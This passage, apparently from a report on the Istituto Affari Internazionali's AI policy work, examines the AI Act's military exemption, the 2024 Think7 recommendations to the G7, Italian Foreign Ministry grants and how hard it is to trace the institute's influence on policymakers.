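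The joint study of March 2024 comes closest to an IAI position on this trade-off, though it is outside the two series and predates the Omnibus by twenty months. Greco and colleagues lean towards simplification, but they also want governments to adopt guidance on responsible AI in public services, to protect people against bias and discrimination. People treated unfairly by a system can rely much less on guidance than on a legal duty. Greco and colleagues do not explain when guidance would be enough, and a later paper on the Omnibus would have been a good place to do so.

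### Military AI

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation involved is public or private. A company that supplies software only for choosing military targets is therefore exempt, as is the army that uses it.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a police force starts to use a surveillance system that a company built for the army, the system comes under the Act for that use, and the police must make sure that it complies. A product sold for both military and civilian purposes is also covered for its civilian uses. In the Act's preamble, EU legislators justify the exemption by saying that national security remains each member state's responsibility and that international law is a more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. The Act therefore leaves the question of how much control a soldier must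 keep over an AI-enabled weapon to national governments and international law.

The defence programme's publications closest to this subject are in the Documenti IAI, outside the two main series. The most relevant is the September 2026 study of AI and the Italian armed forces. In February 2026 Elio Calcagno edited a 28-page volume on multi-domain operations, which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace (IAI Documenti 26|01). In December 2023 Calcagno and Alessandro Marrone edited a study of uncrewed combat aircraft (IAI Documenti 23|24). AI is relevant to both subjects because it can help commanders combine data from many sources and allow aircraft to fly with less human direction.

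## How the work reaches Italian and EU policymakers

The IAI has good access to policymakers. Its researchers share panels with officials, the Foreign Ministry pays for some of its projects, and in 2024 it helped lead the think tanks that advise the G7. There is plenty of evidence of this access on AI, but very little that officials have used the institute's AI publications by citing them, inviting their authors to testify, commissioning work because of them or adopting their recommendations.

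### Think7 in 2024

Think7 (T7) was the institute's most direct route to the G7 leaders. Researchers from many countries wrote 23 policy briefs for its four task forces. The task force heads discussed the recommendations and presented them to an international advisory board. In May 2024 the T7 summarised them in a communiqué to the leaders, who were to meet the following month.

One task force, on science and digitalisation, did most of the work on AI. Francesco Profumo of the Politecnico di Torino led it, and Federica Marconi of the IAI reportedly helped to coordinate it. The communiqué lists chairs and authors but no coordinators, so it is unclear how much say Marconi had over the content. The main AI recommendations of T7 Italy (2024) were to:

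- persuade more organisations to adopt the Code of Conduct, and monitor whether they follow it
- work with the OECD and standards bodies on technical standards and ways to check that AI systems meet them
- build a shared international computing facility for public-interest AI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory
- consider a universal basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI
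- set up a task force on military AI to study its ethical and social effects
- create an independent expert group on standards and ethics for AI in healthcare

The communiqué lists no IAI affiliation for any of the task force chairs or brief authors. Eight people from other organisations wrote the brief on putting the Hiroshima AI Process into practice. One of them, Daniele Gerundino, worked at the research centre of Italy's national standards body, which may partly explain the brief's emphasis on standards. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund and Ester Sabatino of the International Institute for Strategic Studies wrote the brief on military AI. If a government adopted one of these ideas, its authors would deserve credit before the IAI.

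As co-chair, the IAI may have had more influence over the choice of themes and the final summary. The preamble calls for "inclusive and flexible regulatory frameworks" and for G7 countries to bring their rules closer together, much as Greco and colleagues had argued two months earlier. But such language was common in 2024, so the resemblance doesn't show who wrote the passage.

### From the T7 to the Apulia summit

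The G7 leaders met in Apulia, Italy, from 13 to 15 June. In their own communiqué, they supported the Code of Conduct and a system, developed with the OECD, for organisations to report how they apply it. This closely matches the T7's first recommendation.

The dates make it unlikely that the T7 was the cause. When the G7 governments published their principles for advanced AI in October 2023, they had already promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD. Their digital ministers agreed a wider policy framework that December and had reaffirmed it by April 2024, according to Davies (2024), in *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*. The T7 also acknowledged this earlier work by asking the G7 to intensify its efforts to spread the Code. The G7 and the OECD would very probably have continued without this advice.

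The T7's more unusual proposals are a better test of its influence, because fewer people were making them and the G7 had not already agreed to them. The leaders did not adopt the shared computing facility or the basic income. On military AI, they encouraged more countries to endorse existing international declarations on responsible use, but did not create the proposed task force. The T7 proposals they did adopt were mostly things the G7 was already doing.

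Advice can also have smaller effects that comparing two documents would miss. It may reassure officials that experts support a policy, or give a presidency an argument to use with a reluctant government. Evidence of these effects would have to come from drafts of the leaders' text from before and after May, or from someone who negotiated it.

Credit is even harder to assign when several groups give similar advice. Writing for the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, Davies recommended that the G7 agree on a definition of AI and include developing countries. IAI researchers made similar recommendations that year. If the G7 did either, both groups could claim to have recommended it.

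If a think tank got a new commitment into a G7 communiqué, it would matter, because governments seem to take the wording fairly seriously even though nobody can enforce it. Davies reports that the G7 Research Group has assessed 17 of the G7's digital commitments and found average compliance of 85 per cent.

### The Foreign Ministry's grants

The IAI has more regular contact with Italy's Foreign Ministry. It belongs to the Italian Foreign Policy Community, in which the ministry holds a continuing dialogue with five research bodies. The others are Aspen Institute Italia, the Centro Studi di Politica Internazionale (CeSPI), the Rome office of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) and the Istituto per gli Studi di Politica Internazionale (ISPI). The grant the five shared in 2025 was meant to strengthen this community. The dialogue gives researchers at the IAI and its four competitors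 the same chance to put their views to officials.

The 2025 grant decree lists 40 projects, and it shows that the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs was willing to pay for work on AI and technology, though not at the IAI. Three other organisations received money for projects that touched on these subjects:

| Organisation | Project | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| ISPI | German-Italian dialogue for young leaders, with AI among several topics | 30,000 euros |
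| Centro Studi Geopolitica.info | Research on cybersecurity, AI and Italy's international role | 15,000 euros |
| ECFR Italy | Conference on global competition in technology | 10,000 euros |

The decree lists only projects that won funding, so it doesn't show whether the IAI also applied for money to study AI. The grants also don't measure the ministry's overall opinion of the institute. ISPI received 110,000 euros for its projects, only slightly more than the IAI.

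Geopolitica.info used its grant for *GovTech*, a collection of five studies edited by Savini and Staglianò. One of the studies covers Italy's part in cyber diplomacy and AI governance. The collection also identifies an obvious reader for such work inside the ministry, a new directorate general whose duties include international policy on AI. The ministry separately supported *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (2025), a report by Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues on military AI and how to regulate it. The research institute Archivio Disarmo produced it with USPID, an Italian association of scientists for disarmament. Archivio Disarmo is not among the 2025 recipients, so the money probably came from an earlier round. Both grants went to other institutes for work on subjects that the IAI's two main series have barely covered.

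A grant is weak evidence that policymakers used the research, because the ministry awards it before the research is done. Both reports state that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the ministry's. The ministry posts the results on its website, where officials can read them, but this doesn't show that anyone used them.

The same site hosts an IAI Brief from February 2026, Murgia and Marrone's *The European Defence Industry Programme*. Though not about AI, the brief illustrates how hard it is to trace influence even when the subject, the funder and the government's position are all known. The programme provides 1.5 billion euros in EU grants for the defence industry in 2026 and 2027. Murgia and Marrone recommend concentrating the money on a few large projects, above all air and missile defence, instead of spreading it over many small ones. They also support a rule that lets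 up to 35 per cent of a product's component costs come from outside the EU and its partner countries.

Italy had strongly advocated that limit during the negotiations, as the Brief reports. EU governments approved the regulation in December 2025, two months before the Brief came out, so the Brief could not have influenced the vote. The authors may have reached the same view independently, discussed it with officials beforehand or been persuaded by the government's case. The recommendation on large projects is a better test of the Brief's influence, because the EU still has to decide how to use the much bigger defence budget proposed for 2028 to 2034.

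The Brief also shows that a grant's title does not always match the work it pays for. A note on the first page says the Brief belongs to a project on Italian strategic communication, Ukraine and European security. The 2025 decree lists a grant for a project with nearly the same title, meant to study how Italy communicates on Ukraine and on the Mattei Plan, its programme for Africa. A Brief on defence procurement does not closely match that purpose, and would fit better under the IAI's separate grant for work on European defence. A study of AI could likewise be funded by a grant for another subject. Readers can at least see from the note that the ministry paid, whereas the two G7 Papers did not disclose that Microsoft and Google had paid.

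### Parliament, the defence ministry and the EU

According to the Camera dei deputati report on the IAI's activities in 2016, the institute built up its international contacts partly to support decision-making in Italy. Since 2012, it had been the only Italian member of the Council of Councils, a network of leading foreign-policy think tanks. This aim doesn't show how policymakers used the institute's advice.

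Staff write parliamentary dossiers to prepare members for debates and meetings, so these are a natural place to look for signs that policymakers use the institute's work. In December 2025 the research offices of the Senato della Repubblica and the Camera dei deputati wrote one for a meeting in Brussels on the AI Act, *Riunione interparlamentare "Democrazia, innovazione e legge sull'intelligenza artificiale"*. Its introduction explains the Act with links to EU legislation and official web pages, and cites no think tank. The staff used Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness to support the case that Europe needs to catch up in AI. Relying on official sources is understandable in a guide to a law, where the official text is more useful than commentary on it.

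The meeting itself would have left little public record of any influence a think tank had on it. The draft programme lists speakers from the European Commission, the Council of Europe, the Irish government and the Danish presidency of the EU Council. Invited stakeholders could also attend, but the organisers held the meeting in private, under a rule that forbids participants to reveal who said what.

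In 2026 the Italian Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a strategy for adopting AI throughout its organisation. On the web page introducing it, the ministry credits its minister, Guido Crosetto, with promoting the strategy and mentions no outside contributors. If the ministry completed the strategy before the IAI published its September study of AI and the armed forces, any influence would have had to come through earlier drafts or conversations.

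Such conversations are quite possible. The ministry has posted the CV of Alessandro Marrone, who heads the institute's defence programme, on its website under an article of Italy's transparency law that covers people who hold consultancy or similar posts with public bodies. This suggests that he has worked with the ministry in some formal capacity, but nothing in the CV indicates that the work concerned AI.

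Murgia and Marrone's Brief cites a European Parliament study on joint defence projects published a month earlier. This is a case of the institute using EU research, rather than EU policymakers using the institute's. Think tanks often turn official research into shorter advice for a national audience, which can be useful to Italian officials without having any effect in Brussels.

The T7 communiqué, the 2025 grant decree, the introduction to the parliamentary dossier and the defence ministry's web page cite no IAI publication on AI. These four texts are too few to support a general conclusion. Citations may well appear in committee hearings, the European Parliament's own research and academic journals, which are the next places to check. Scholars do cite IAI Commentaries on other subjects, such as one from 2023 on Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's visit to Washington and European policy on Tunisia.

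IAI researchers also write for other outlets. In October 2024, the magazine World Energy published Greco and Maremonti's *Global governance, the challenge*, about the difficulty of agreeing on AI rules with China. Eni, the Italian energy company, hosts a copy on its website. The article probably brought the argument to business readers who don't read IAI Papers, but its publication doesn't show that anyone adopted the argument.

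### Darnis and Marrone on the institute's influence

Darnis and Marrone (2017), both connected with the institute, studied its influence on Italian policy in *The Istituto Affari Internazionali as non-state actor for Italy's foreign policy*. They used the IAI's archives and interviews with its founders and leading figures to examine how a private think tank can help shape a state's foreign and defence policy. The article grew out of a paper that Jean-Pierre Darnis and Carolina De Simone presented to the Italian Political Science Association in 2014.

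Marrone had worked at the IAI for ten years when the article appeared. The IAI also published a Commentary by Darnis on French foreign policy in the same month that it listed the article. Their position probably helped them find documents and people that an outsider would have missed. But it also gave them a reason to think well of the institute, and founders are likely to remember best the occasions when ministers listened.

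The article's choice of evidence matters more than its authors' loyalty to the institute. An institute's archive can show what it sent to a ministry and whom it met, but only the ministry's files, or officials with no tie to the institute, can show whether the advice changed a decision. The article also predates the IAI's work on the G7 and AI by seven years, so it can suggest how the institute tries to influence policy but cannot show that it succeeded on AI.

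Outside assessments do not fill the gap. The 2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index, compiled at the University of Pennsylvania, ranked the IAI among the world's top twenty think tanks in both foreign policy and defence. It relied on nominations and ratings from other experts, so it measures reputation. Historians such as Daniele Pasquinucci and Piero Graglia have written about the institute independently, but mainly as part of Altiero Spinelli's career, which ended decades before the institute's work on AI.
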